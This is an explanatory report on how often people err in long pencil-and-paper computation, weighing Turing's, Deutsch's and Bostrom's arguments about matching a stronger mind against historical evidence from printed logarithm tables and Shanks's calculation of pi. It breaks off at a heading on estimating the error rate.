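# Errors in long hand computation, and whether slow minds can reproduce a stronger mind's work

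## The question: can slow minds with pencil and paper match a stronger one?

Hand computation is calculating with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. Until electronic machines took over the work in the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was a person employed to add, multiply and look up figures according to set instructions. Human computers produced tables of logarithms, astronomical almanacs and hundreds of decimals of pi, but they also made mistakes.

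Since the 1930s, mathematicians have had good reason to think that a person following simple rules can carry out any computation, given enough paper and time. If thinking is a kind of computation, slow people could in principle work through a faster or stronger mind's steps by hand and reach the same results. That would be a reason to doubt that any being could have thoughts forever beyond human reach. But the argument works only if people do the steps correctly, and they sometimes make mistakes. Whether these mistakes defeat the argument or only make the work longer depends on how often people err, what kinds of error they make, and how many of the errors someone catches.

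### Turing's human computer

The mathematical half of the argument comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936). The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to show that no general procedure can decide which formulas of logic are provable. To do that, he needed an exact account of what a procedure is, which he developed by describing a person working at a desk.

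The person writes on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, though Turing argued that a single row of squares (a tape) would serve as well. The person uses finitely many symbols, can see only a limited number of squares at a glance, and is always in one of finitely many "states of mind". The squares in view and the state of mind together determine the next move. In each move, the person changes one symbol or looks at another square a limited distance away, and may also change state of mind. Anything more complicated can be broken down into a sequence of these moves.

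"State of mind" is the vaguest term in this account, and Turing offered a way to do without it. A computer can always stop and forget about the job, as long as he leaves a note saying how to go on. Turing imagined one who "never does more than one step at a sitting" and ends each sitting by writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then contain everything the next step requires. Anyone who can read the note can take that step, so the work need not fit into one lifetime.

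Turing then built the person's rules into an imaginary machine, with one machine state for each state of mind, and showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of all the others. The universal machine looks up each move in the other machine's rules, which are written on its tape as a string of letters. A person who has learned the universal machine's finite table of rules can likewise carry out any written program.

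According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing claimed that his machines can do anything a human being could do by a definite method. He conceded that arguments for this are bound to be appeals to intuition. The case for the slow person with a pencil needs only the converse, that people can do what the machines do. This is easier to support because it requires only that people can follow a machine's table of instructions.

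The result has two limits. Turing proved that there are well-defined sequences of digits that no such machine can compute, so the argument applies to a stronger mind only if that mind's work is itself computation. The argument also covers only how slow people could carry out a fully specified procedure, not how they would find one.

Turing's person also never makes a mistake. Turing allowed only finitely many symbols and states of mind because, with infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little and could be confused. He noted that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, and that a reader who meets "Theorem 157767733443477" twice in a very long paper has to compare the figures one at a time, "possibly ticking the figures off in pencil". He divided the work into steps too small to confuse and assumed that the person gets each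 one right. That assumption is proper in a definition, but it idealises real people at desks, and the rest of this report depends on how much it leaves out.

### Speed, memory and quality

The physicist David Deutsch supplies the other half of the argument in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He holds that the laws of physics make computation universal, meaning that a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever physical objects do, in any detail, "provided it is given enough time and memory". A brain is a physical object, and so is any stronger thinker, so some program can reproduce what either does. By Turing's argument, a person with a pencil could run that program.

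In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why artificial intelligences would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that brains can already run any program, and that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". He said people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He acknowledged practical limits, since people die and some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve.

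Deutsch took the side of software. He rejected the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that human brains cannot, much as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. He argued that special hardware for such ideas could only be more computer, and that an artificial device sending the same signals to the rest of the brain would work as well. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. He also cited a literacy survey in which about a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, what they lack is knowledge and circumstances that would make them want to acquire it. This dispute is about what people can learn to do. But greater willingness to learn does not settle how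 often someone who has learned to total a deposit slip gets the total wrong.

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguishes three ways in which a mind could far exceed human ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in an online reference work, defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system over a wide range of general tasks. Their *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates the three with a machine that invents general relativity within an hour, a team of Einsteins, and the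 gap between Einstein and a person with an intellectual disability.

Slow people with unlimited time, or unlimited numbers of them, might match the speed and collective forms of superintelligence, but the quality form is harder to match. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, without having to be better or faster at the things humans already do. Each form has its own "direct reach", the tasks it is suited to, so a large number of lesser minds may fail where one better mind succeeds. All three forms have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. But people who build a stronger machine and let it do the thinking have not reproduced its work by hand. Before the book, Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*,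 that qualitative advantages "may be even more important" than processing power and memory capacity.

There is only thin evidence that more people cannot make up for lower ability. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* noted that the world may now have a thousand or more times as many composers as it had in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, most of them better trained, yet it does not have a thousand Mozarts. He attributed this to organisation, because a field can hire more people without its members being able to pay attention to more of them. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the facts without assuming that a Mozart can do something that a large enough number of lesser composers cannot.

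Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Deutsch is describing what is possible in principle and Bostrom, in this summary, is describing what people can do in practice. If a quality superintelligence is a program, a person could execute it by hand, though extremely slowly and without becoming any smarter.

### What speed and memory leave out

More time and paper let a person take more steps, but they don't make each step more accurate. A slip is a mistake in a step the person knows how to do, such as dropping a digit, forgetting a carry or copying a line twice. More knowledge doesn't prevent slips, and neither does more paper by itself. *Superintelligence 5* lists reliability as a separate hardware advantage of digital minds, alongside faster components, more components and better memory, so by that account human hardware is limited by more than speed and memory.

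The mathematician John von Neumann gave the clearest statement of the difficulty, as it applies to machines, before either Deutsch or Bostrom made his argument. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), he complained that formal logic treats all finite sequences of correct steps as equally good, even those too long for the lifetime of the universe. He said length matters for a real computing device because longer sequences take more time and because every component has a small but non-zero chance of failing at each operation. Over a long enough chain, these chances add up, "if unchecked", to "complete unreliability".

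He estimated that a fast machine might perform 10^12 operations (a million million) on a typical problem, so its chance of error at each one had to be much smaller than 1 in 10^12. Telephone engineers of the day considered a relay acceptable if it failed once in 10^8 operations and excellent if it failed once in 10^9. An excellent relay would therefore fail about a thousand times during such a problem.

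The practical limits that Deutsch conceded to Patel, finite lives and problems that would outlast the universe, both fall under von Neumann's first reason, slowness. Patience can make up for slowness but not for his second reason, unreliability, because the longer the work goes on, the more likely it is to contain an error. Deutsch recognizes this in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he makes error correction a condition of any computation of unlimited length. Von Neumann later showed how to build gates with low error rates out of gates with higher ones, as *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic* records.

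### The arithmetic of a long chain

Let p be the per-step error rate, the probability that a person does one step of a procedure wrongly. The chance of doing that step correctly is 1 − p. If the steps do not affect one another, the chance of getting two in a row right is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting n in a row right is

(1 − p)^n.

The chance of making no error in n steps, (1 − p)^n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any p above zero. The half-success length is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to one half. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p). For small p the denominator is very nearly p, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the half-success length is about 0.69/p.

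| Per-step error rate | Half-success length | Chance of no error in 1,000 steps | Chance of no error in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps | about 1 in 23,000 | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 steps | 90% | effectively zero |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 steps | 99.9% | 37% |

Suppose a human computer takes ten seconds over each step and works eight hours a day. At one error in 100 steps, the chance of having made no errors falls to one half in under twelve minutes. At one in 10,000, this takes about two and a half days, and at one in a million, about 240 working days. Making each step ten times as reliable only allows a computation ten times as long, so an error-free computation of a trillion steps would be hopeless at any of these rates.

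It would be hopeless if the formula described the situation. The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors, that every error is fatal, and that errors are independent.

People who compute for a living do correct errors. A check is a further operation that shows whether an earlier one was wrong, such as adding a column a second time from the bottom up. If checks catch 99 of every 100 errors and the person computing repairs those, the rate of surviving errors falls to a hundredth of p and the half-success length grows a hundredfold, from 69 steps to about 6,900 in the worst row of the table. Checking adds work, however, and can introduce errors of its own.

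Not every error spoils the result. Turing's tape holds both the figures of the answer and "rough notes" that the machine later erases. A wrong digit does no harm in a note that nobody reads again, but it can ruin everything after it if all later steps depend on that number. The formula gives the chance of a record with no errors, which is a stricter standard than a correct answer.

Errors can fail to be independent in two ways, with opposite effects. Within one person's work, they may bunch together, which raises the chance of a clean run. If a computer makes no slips on half of his days and slips at 2 steps in 100 on the other half, his average rate is 1 in 100, but his chance of a clean run of 69 steps on a day picked at random is about 62 per cent, compared with the formula's 50. Between people, shared errors make comparing results less reliable. If two computers each err independently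 once in 100 steps, both will go wrong at the same step only once in 10,000, and comparing their results will expose nearly all other errors. But comparison will miss the error if both misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. A common error is a wrong result that several workers reach without copying from each other, and their agreement makes it look sound. A copied error is a wrong result that later work takes from earlier work, so a hundred matching copies are no better evidence than one.

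## Errors in printed mathematical tables, 1596 to 1834

Printed tables are the best early record of what happens when people compute by hand for years on end. Until cheap electronic calculators arrived, anyone who needed a logarithm, a sine or the position of the moon looked it up in a book of figures that human computers had worked out. To multiply two numbers, a reader looked up their logarithms, added them, and found the number whose logarithm was the sum. Surveyors, engineers and insurers had their own tables, but navigators depended on tables most. A navigator could find his longitude by measuring the angle between the moon and a star, looking up the Greenwich time at which the almanac predicted that angle, and comparing that time with the local time on board. An error in the almanac would therefore give him the wrong position.

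### How errors got in

In *The calculating engine* (Edinburgh Review, 1834), Dionysius Lardner, who gave popular lectures on science, described how errors got into printed tables. Project Gutenberg lists the article under Charles Babbage, whose calculating machine it describes. Errors could enter at four stages. A human computer could make an arithmetic mistake, a copyist could miswrite the result in the clean manuscript, and a compositor could pick up the wrong piece of type. Even after the printer had corrected the proofs, the inking balls could pull loose type out of the page, and a pressman could put it back in the wrong place.

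Lardner picked forty tables at random from the catalogue of a private library of 140 volumes of tables and counted more than 3,700 errors in their own errata lists. One reader had found over a thousand errors in the first edition of a set of tables that the British government published for sailors. The official tables for correcting lunar distances came with seven large pages of errata, which listed more than 1,100 errors and contained mistakes themselves. Someone recomputed a single page of Charles Hutton's multiplication table and found about forty errors.

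These numbers are less alarming given the size of the tables. Lardner estimated that the 140 volumes held more than 16,000 square feet of figures. If the forty tables were of average size, they covered about 4,600 square feet, with less than one acknowledged error per square foot. But errata lists contain only the errors that somebody noticed, and Hutton's page suggests how many more a recomputation might find.

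None of these counts gives an error rate, because Lardner did not say how many entries the tables held. A rough rate can be calculated for the logarithms that Adriaan Vlacq published at Gouda in 1628, which gave ten decimals for every number up to 100,000. In the 1870s the Scottish table-maker Edward Sang checked Vlacq's logarithms from 20,000 to 30,000 against his own calculations and found forty-two errors, or about one in every 240 entries. Vlacq printed 150 logarithms to a page, so if the errors fell at random, about half of the pages Sang checked had none.

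That rate measures errors in finished entries, after whatever checking Vlacq did, so it is a poor guide to how often single steps went wrong. Vlacq had filled in this part of the table himself, and to save labour he worked to only twelve places, which often left the tenth in doubt. Some of the forty-two errors may therefore come from correct arithmetic on too few digits rather than from slips.

### Errors that later tables copied

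Babbage came across the best-known of Vlacq's errors while preparing a logarithm table for the survey of Ireland. Denis Roegel (2012), in *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)*, reprints the short paper in which Babbage listed six of these errors and guessed at their causes.

| Number | Last five digits in Vlacq | Correct digits | Cause, according to Babbage |
|---|---|---|---|
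| 24,626 | 39751 | 38751 | Printer |
| 38,962 | 13420 | 12420 | Printer |
| 57,628 | 35875 | 35475 | Type fell out and changed places with the 4 below |
| 57,629 | 10436 | 10836 | The same accident |
| 63,747 | 97412 | 97512 | Probably the computer |
| 67,951 | 58424 | 58524 | Probably the computer |

Later publishers mostly printed seven decimals instead of ten, but this did not get rid of the errors. The correct logarithm of 57,628 ends in 5475, so the seventh decimal stays 5 when the last three digits are rounded off. Vlacq's value ends in 5875, which rounds up, so a publisher who shortened it printed 6 as the seventh decimal.

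According to Lardner, thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 all had the six errors, as did others from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. In Babbage's own list, however, Taylor's table of 1792 and three editions of Hutton's have the right figures for the first two numbers and the wrong ones for the other four. Somebody had evidently corrected the first two errors but copied the rest.

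The errors also reached China. Babbage found all six in a table in Chinese characters that belonged to the Royal Society, and he concluded that its makers had copied Vlacq. Roegel (2012), in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, dates these tables to about 1721 and thinks Jesuit missionaries produced them. The makers replaced Vlacq's numerals with Chinese ones, kept his errors, and added a few of their own, including a misprint in the last number of the first volume. Roegel adds that Babbage may have already known the origin, because the table-maker Georg Vega had mentioned it in 1794.

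These errors were copied, so all these books count as only one source for the logarithm of 57,628. Vega's table of 1794, published 166 years after Vlacq's, was free of all six. Another of Vlacq's errors lasted even longer. *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, a letter of 1872, reports that a reader in Milwaukee had pointed out an error in the logarithm of 52,943. Sang traced it to a misprint in Vlacq, 85868 for 85468, and found it in Sherwin, Taylor, Callet, Hutton and the 1841 edition of Babbage.

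### Errors that spread within a table

A French calculator had computed the same tables as Taylor without knowing of his work, and the manuscript survived. Comparing the two revealed nineteen errors in Taylor's tables. Lardner examined them and blamed eighteen on carrying, the step in addition where a column's total reaches ten and the person adding must add one to the next column. The other error was a 9 turned upside down in the press. He thought it curious that people who never forgot their addition tables should forget a digit they had held in mind for only a moment.

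The eighteen errors came from fewer than eighteen slips, because human computers worked out many entries from earlier ones. One forgotten carry in the sine of 25° 5′ 4″ also spoiled the next five sines, and another slip spoiled two sines in a row. Lardner counted twelve separate slips, half of them forgotten carries and half carries that should not have been made. The true number may be eleven, because one slip could explain Taylor's errors in both the tangent and cotangent of 23° 48′ 19″. The logarithms of an angle's tangent and cotangent always add up to the same total, and Taylor's wrong figures add up just as the right ones do (6087 + 3913 and 5987 + 4013 both make 10,000). Whoever computed the cotangent had probably subtracted the wrong tangent from that total, in which case adding the two as a check would not have revealed the error.

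The published corrections to Taylor's table also contained errors. The Nautical Almanac for 1832 printed the nineteen errata. The Almanac for 1833 then printed a correction to that list, changing an angle of 4° 18′ 3″ to 14° 18′ 2″. The correct angle was 14° 18′ 3″. Lardner suggested that the Almanac for 1836 should carry an "Erratum of the Erratum of the Errata".

An error can also shrink as the work goes on. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large collection of trigonometric tables published in 1596, began its cotangents with a number whose last nine digits were wrong. According to Lardner, the computers' method made the error smaller with each entry, until it disappeared on the eighty-sixth page. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recomputed the bad pages and published them in 1607. (Lardner mistakenly puts this thirteen years after the original.) By then many uncorrected copies were in circulation, and Schulze's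 Berlin tables of 1778 copied the faulty part from one of them. Pitiscus's corrected pages introduced a new mistake by swapping the words for "base" and "hypotenuse".

Lardner did not give the procedure that made the error shrink, but a procedure could do this by carrying only part of each entry's error into the next. If each new entry carried 99 per cent of the previous entry's error, an error of a billion units in the last decimal place would fall below half a unit after about 2,100 entries, and rounding would remove it.

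Other procedures magnify errors. In the method of differences, a computer builds a table by addition alone. Lardner's example was the fourth powers, 1, 16, 81, 256, 625 and so on. Subtracting each from the next gives a row of first differences, subtracting those gives second differences, and in the fourth row every difference is 24. Working backwards from the 24s, a person who can only add can extend the table as far as he likes. (Repeating the subtractions on a finished table is a way to check it, called differencing.) But if he makes one third difference too large by 1 and carries on from it, the fourth power will be wrong by 120 ten lines later and by 161,700 a hundred lines later.

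Under the formula (1 − p)^n, the tables of cotangents and fourth powers both count as failures, although only the table of fourth powers has a wrong last entry.

### Doing the work twice

The obvious remedy was to have two people do each calculation and compare the results. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, used this method for the Nautical Almanac from the 1760s. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, he hired two computers for the first half of each year, two more for the second half, and a "comparer" who checked their work and corrected mistakes. One of the computers was John Edwards, a preacher, who earned six pounds and five shillings for each month of finished tables. After he died in 1784, his widow Mary applied to continue the work. She had done nearly all of it since Maskelyne first hired her husband. Payroll names are therefore a poor guide to who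 did the calculations, which matters when a check depends on two people working independently.

Maskelyne's comparers could catch a slip by one computer, but they were much less likely to catch an error in the tables both computers used, because two careful people who look up the same wrong figure will agree. The astronomer Francis Baily reported finding more than five hundred errors in the solar and lunar tables on which the Almanac had long relied. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Almanac's accuracy later attracted satire and criticism, and that its management changed hands in 1818 and again in 1831.

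The largest project of this kind began in France in 1793. The revolutionary government was dividing the right angle into a hundred parts instead of ninety, so it needed new trigonometric tables. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that he was ordered to produce accurate tables and also "a monument to calculation". He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory, and he split the work among three groups. A handful of leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. A second group turned the formulas into starting numbers, prepared the sheets and checked the results. The third and largest group filled in the sheets by the method of differences, using only addition and subtraction. Lardner reported that the computers who made the fewest errors were those who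 knew nothing beyond addition.

Accounts of the workshop probably exaggerate its size. Lardner wrote of nearly a hundred computers in the third group, and de Prony gave sixty to eighty in 1801 and 150 to 200 in 1832. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the salary lists and concluded that there were probably never more than twenty or twenty-five. The computers finished around the middle of 1796, with two manuscript sets of about 9,000 pages each, which nobody ever printed in full.

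De Prony's scheme limited errors in two ways. The second group calculated certain entries, which Roegel calls pivots, directly from the formulas, typically one every 200 lines. A computer who had filled in the lines between by addition could compare his last result with the next pivot, so an error could grow only a little before someone saw it. De Prony also had two separate teams do all the calculations.

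Roegel finds that the two surviving sets are nearly identical, apart from the logarithms of the first 10,000 numbers. Where one set has a wrong value, the other almost certainly has the same wrong value. Sang, who had never seen the manuscripts, was convinced that the computers had swapped sheets and corrected them to match. Roegel thinks this is exaggerated, although he did find one place where somebody had apparently concealed an error. He thinks the checkers compared the two versions and had work redone until they agreed, and that people later pasted the same corrections into both. Once two sets have been reconciled like this, their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Any evidence from the double calculation was in the first, unreconciled results, which were on draft sheets that the bound volumes do not include.

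Rounding could also make the tables wrong when every addition was right. De Prony wanted twelve reliable decimals and had the computers work to fourteen, which allowed an error of up to 50 units in the fourteenth place. Roegel repeated the additions by machine, without slips, under two of the rounding rules he found in the manuscripts. For one stretch near 199,600, the result is 60 units off under the usual rule and 3 units off under the other, which keeps an extra digit during the work. De Prony's instructions did not make clear which rule to use, and the computers or their supervisors seem to have decided for themselves.

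### The star chi Cephei

Lardner's most damaging evidence against double calculation was that people working separately sometimes made the same mistake. He wrote that de Prony had on many occasions seen three or more computers return the same wrong number, and that William Stratford, who ran the Nautical Almanac, had observed something similar more than once. He gave no details of these cases, but he did for another, which involved a star in the constellation Cepheus.

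The Astronomical Society had two people separately compute its star catalogue, and Stratford then carefully compared and examined their results. When Baily later recalculated part of the catalogue, he noticed an inconsistency in the entry for chi Cephei and suspected its right ascension, the sky's equivalent of longitude. The two people had agreed on that value to the last figure, and Stratford had passed it. Baily worked it out afresh and got the same number. He discovered by accident, while going over the calculation a second time, that the number was wrong and that he had made the same mistake as they had.

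If errors were independent, this would be very unlikely. Suppose each person gets one step in a hundred wrong, and each of the nine possible wrong digits is equally likely. The chance that two people make the same error at a given step is then about 1 in 90,000, and for three people it is about 1 in 81 million. A catalogue has many steps, but too few to make it likely that three people would share an error.

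A shared mistake is much less surprising if some steps are traps, which catch everyone who reaches them. A step might call for a subtraction where habit suggests an addition, or for a figure from the less obvious of two columns. (Lardner did not say what the mistake over chi Cephei was.) Suppose that one slip in a hundred is of this kind. Two computers, or even thirty, will then all agree on a wrong result about once in 10,000 steps. Adding people quickly removes independent errors but not these shared ones, so traps limit how reliable repetition can make the work.

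Lowering that limit requires changing how the work is done. Lardner said that separate computation is a more decisive check when the computers use different methods, since a second method need not lead to the same error. Baily likewise became suspicious because he had noticed a discrepancy, even though the two computers' results matched.

It is hard to say how common such traps were. Lardner called the chi Cephei case one of the most notable examples he knew, so it was presumably unusual, and neither he nor Baily counted how many errors the same double calculation had caught. The case does show that competent people who are trying to be careful can make the same error.

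### How far to trust Lardner, and what proofreading could do

Lardner's article promoted Babbage's difference engine, a machine that was to calculate tables and set them in type, so he had a reason to make existing tables look hopeless. He argued that only machinery could make errors impossible. The article was a write-up of lectures he gave on a tour of northern English cities in early 1834, and the historian Doron Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, traces its emphasis on errors to that tour. Lardner's hosts thought the engine too difficult for a popular audience, so he played down the mathematics and dramatized the errors.

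Errors led Babbage to start work on his calculating engine. In 1821 he and John Herschel were checking two human computers' results against each other, and the number of disagreements made him exclaim, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam". But Swade finds that four of the five papers Babbage wrote about the engine in 1822 explore its mathematical possibilities, and that errors matter most in the fifth, an open letter seeking support. Babbage also recognized that a machine could make errors, and planned devices to guard against them.

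Swade also complains that Lardner ignored how tables were gradually corrected through use. Lardner had argued that for each error somebody found, a great many must remain. This would be true of a table that nobody used, but people used logarithm tables for centuries and reported the mistakes they found. The mathematician J. W. L. Glaisher's *On Errors in Tables of Logarithms of Numbers* drew on a paper he had presented in 1872, "On the Progress to Accuracy of Logarithmic Tables". The tables did become more accurate, though sometimes very slowly, as in the 1872 case of the logarithm of 52,943.

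Babbage's logarithm table, published in 1827, shows what patient checking could do without a machine. He took most of the logarithms from earlier tables and had readers compare his proofs with the tables of Callet, Hutton, Vega, Briggs, Gardiner and Taylor, in nine readings. Before the printer cast the pages as solid metal plates, from which no type could fall out, the readers found thirty-two errors, eighteen of them in the small dots that marked rounded digits. They found eight more in the plates. Seventeen of the forty were wrong figures in the main table of about 98,000 logarithms, or about one in every 5,800 entries. This is the rate of copying and typesetting errors, since the readers did not redo the arithmetic.

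According to a note of 1827 that Roegel reprints, one of the readings introduced an error into the table. The logarithm of 24,626 correctly ended in 3939 through the first three readings, but a second set of readers, working from books that still had Vlacq's error, changed the ending to 3940. Later readers caught the mistake in the plates. The Astronomical Society's summary of Babbage's paper, as Roegel reprints it, also has 3940 in a column of correct logarithms.

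Readers reported several errors in Babbage's table in the decades after its second edition of 1831, including wrong figures for 102,467, 103,000 and 106,888, although History of Information's *The Most Widely Used Work of Computer Pioneer Charles Babbage* states that nobody found any more. All three are in the last 8,000 entries. Babbage's best source, Vega's table, served only up to 100,000, and Gardiner's stopped at 102,100. Babbage had copied the last stretch from Callet, and his proofreaders also checked it against Callet in the fourth reading, where they could no longer use Vega.

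## Shanks's calculation of pi and the discovery of its errors, 1850 to 1947

William Shanks's calculation of pi is a better guide than the printed tables to how often a human computer makes mistakes, because it is clear which numbers he had to work out and to how many digits. Later calculators also traced several of his errors to the exact digit. Shanks (1812–1882) ran a boarding school in a small mining town in County Durham and calculated in his spare time. He published pi to 707 decimal places, of which the first 527 were correct.

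### Machin's formula

Shanks found pi by way of arctangents. The arctangent of x is the angle whose tangent is x, and in the units mathematicians use (radians) the arctangent of 1 is exactly a quarter of pi. For x between −1 and 1, an endless sum gives its value:

arctan x = x − x^3/3 + x^5/5 − x^7/7 + ...

Setting x equal to 1 would give pi directly, but very slowly. Brian Hayes (2014), in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi*, puts the number of terms needed for 700 digits at more than 10^700. The sum converges much faster when x is small, and in 1706 John Machin found a way to use two small values:

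π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Hayes works it through to five decimals, with three terms from each series:

- arctan(1/5) ≈ 0.20000 − 0.00267 + 0.00006 = 0.19739
- arctan(1/239) ≈ 0.00418 (the second and third terms are too small to matter)
- π ≈ 4 × (4 × 0.19739 − 0.00418) = 4 × 0.78538 = 3.14152

The true value begins 3.14159. Each term of the first series is less than a twenty-fifth of the one before, so each new term adds about 1.4 correct decimal places.

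For 707 decimals, Shanks needed 506 terms of arctan(1/5), each carried to 709 places, and about 150 terms of arctan(1/239). No step was harder than long division, and some were much easier. Dividing by 25 to get the next odd power of 1/5 is the same as multiplying by 4 and moving the decimal point two places. Some terms soon settle into a short repeating pattern: (1/5)^9/9 is 0.000000056888..., and Shanks could fill in the 8s without calculating.

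The hard part was keeping the figures in order. Half of the 506 terms have a plus sign, and Hayes calculates that adding them in one piece would take 253 rows of 709 digits, on a sheet two metres wide and one metre high. Splitting the sum makes the sheets manageable but requires more copying and more carrying between pieces. Erwin Engert, an enthusiast who tried Machin's formula by hand to 20 and then 40 digits, had so much trouble keeping columns aligned that he printed ruled forms for the larger attempt.

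### From 530 places to 707

Shanks began calculating pi late in 1850. As a boy he had learned arithmetic from William Rutherford, who later taught at the Royal Military Academy and calculated pi himself. Several earlier long values of pi contained errors. According to MacTutor's *A chronology of π*, only 112 of De Lagny's 127 places (1719) were correct, 136 of Vega's 140 (1794), and 152 of the 208 in an early value of Rutherford's. In 1852 Rutherford sent the Royal Society a new value to 440 places, in *On the extension of the value of the ratio of the circumference*. In his referee's report (1853), William Henry Smyth noted that the paper corrected an error in the earlier value.

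Shanks published his own value in three stages. An article published under Rutherford's name in January 1853 gave 530 places. Rutherford had confirmed the first 440, and the other 90 were also right, apart from a few misprints and a difference in the last two digits that rounding could explain. That spring Shanks published a book extending the value to 607 places. In 1873, after leaving pi alone for twenty years, he resumed the two arctangents where he had stopped and reached 707 places. He was building on the erroneous figures of 1853, so careful calculation could not make the hundred new digits right.

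### The dropped zero

The first mistake was in the term 1/(497 × 5^497) of the series for arctan(1/5). In January 1853 Shanks had this term to 530 places, and for the book he needed it to 609. D. F. Ferguson found the mistake. *A New Approximation to π* (1947), by Smith, Wrench and Ferguson, gives the correct digits and the ones Ferguson believed Shanks had used.

| | Places 528 to 547 of the term |
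|---|---|
| Correct | 00804 82897 38430 58350 |
| Shanks | 00848 28973 84305 83501 |

Shanks left out the zero in the 531st place, the first new digit of the extension, which moved every later digit one place to the left. Hayes puts the zero in the 530th place, but Shanks's published total fits only the 531st.

This digit is easy to miss. At this point in the division by 497, the remainder is 24. Bringing down a zero makes 240, which is less than 497, so the next digit is 0. Bringing down another zero makes 2,400, so the digit after that is 4. Shanks may have skipped the 0 and written the 4. Hayes thinks he was copying instead, because the digits of this term repeat every 210 places and he could have taken them from earlier in the term. But the repetition begins only after the 497th place, so the digits he needed had not yet appeared in the term. If he copied them, he took them from somewhere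 else, such as a worked-out value of 1/497.

Machin's formula for pi multiplies arctan(1/5) by 16. The dropped zero and a smaller slip two places later made the arctangent too large by about 0.44 of a unit in the 530th place, which made pi too large by about 7 units in that place. The correct digits of pi in places 528 to 530 are 494. Adding 7 gives 501, and the carry makes the 528th digit the first wrong one.

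### The other errors

Nobody used the physical worksheets to trace these errors. The book printed the separate terms only to 530 places, so only the two totals were available for the extension. Hayes took the difference between Shanks's arctan(1/5) and the true value, subtracted it in turn from each of the 506 terms, and looked for a result that a simple slip could have produced. Most results were meaningless, but in the term with 497 he saw the correct digits shifted by one place. Engert had found the same slip before him, as had Ferguson in 1946. Putting this slip into a correct calculation reproduces Shanks's digits for 39 places in a row, which could hardly happen by chance.

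The match then ends, because Shanks made other mistakes.

| First place affected | Series | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 531 | arctan(1/5) | Zero left out of 1/(497 × 5^497) |
| 533 | arctan(1/5) | One digit too large by 1 |
| 569 | arctan(1/5) | Digits left out of another term |
| 592 | arctan(1/239) | Unexplained |
| 602 | arctan(1/5) | Unexplained |

Ferguson and Hayes explain the mistake at the 569th place differently. In the 1947 report, Ferguson wrote that Shanks had left out everything from that place onwards in the term 1/(29 × 5^29). Hayes understood Ferguson to mean a different term, 1/(145 × 5^145), which he calls term 72 because he counts from zero. He found that skipping five of this term's digits and closing the gap gives Shanks's total, but cutting the term short does not.

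Calculation shows that both explanations work. From the 569th place, Ferguson's term continues 17241 37931, so leaving out the rest lowers the total by that amount. Hayes's term continues 68965 51724 13793. Skipping the first five digits puts 51724 13793 in place of 68965 51724, which also lowers the total by 17241 37931. The two reductions agree at every later place too, because 145 is 5 × 29 and both terms run through the same repeating digits of 1/29. It is therefore impossible to tell from Shanks's published totals which slip he made. Hayes is right that cutting short the term with 145 does not reproduce the error, but this does not count against the term that Ferguson named in 1947.

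Shanks lost one digit of one term and some of the later digits of another. Popular accounts, including the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shanks, William* (2008) and MacTutor's *William Shanks*, wrongly attribute the errors to his omitting two terms. If he had omitted 1/(29 × 5^29), his value of pi would have gone wrong at about the 20th place, where anyone could have seen it.

The last mistake in the table is in the 602nd place of Shanks's value of arctan(1/5). Once the earlier slips are allowed for, that digit should have been 7, but Shanks had 4 in 1853. When he returned to the calculation in 1873, he changed the final eight digits without saying why. The 4 became a 2, which roughly doubled the error. Hayes could find no simple slip that explains either version.

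None of these mistakes destroyed much of the work. Someone who knew about the three slips at places 531, 533 and 569 could correct the total for arctan(1/5) with three small additions or subtractions, without redoing any of the other five hundred terms. Pi would then be correct to 590 places instead of 527. Finding the slips took more work than correcting them, since it required a second calculation of pi.

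### An estimate of the error rate

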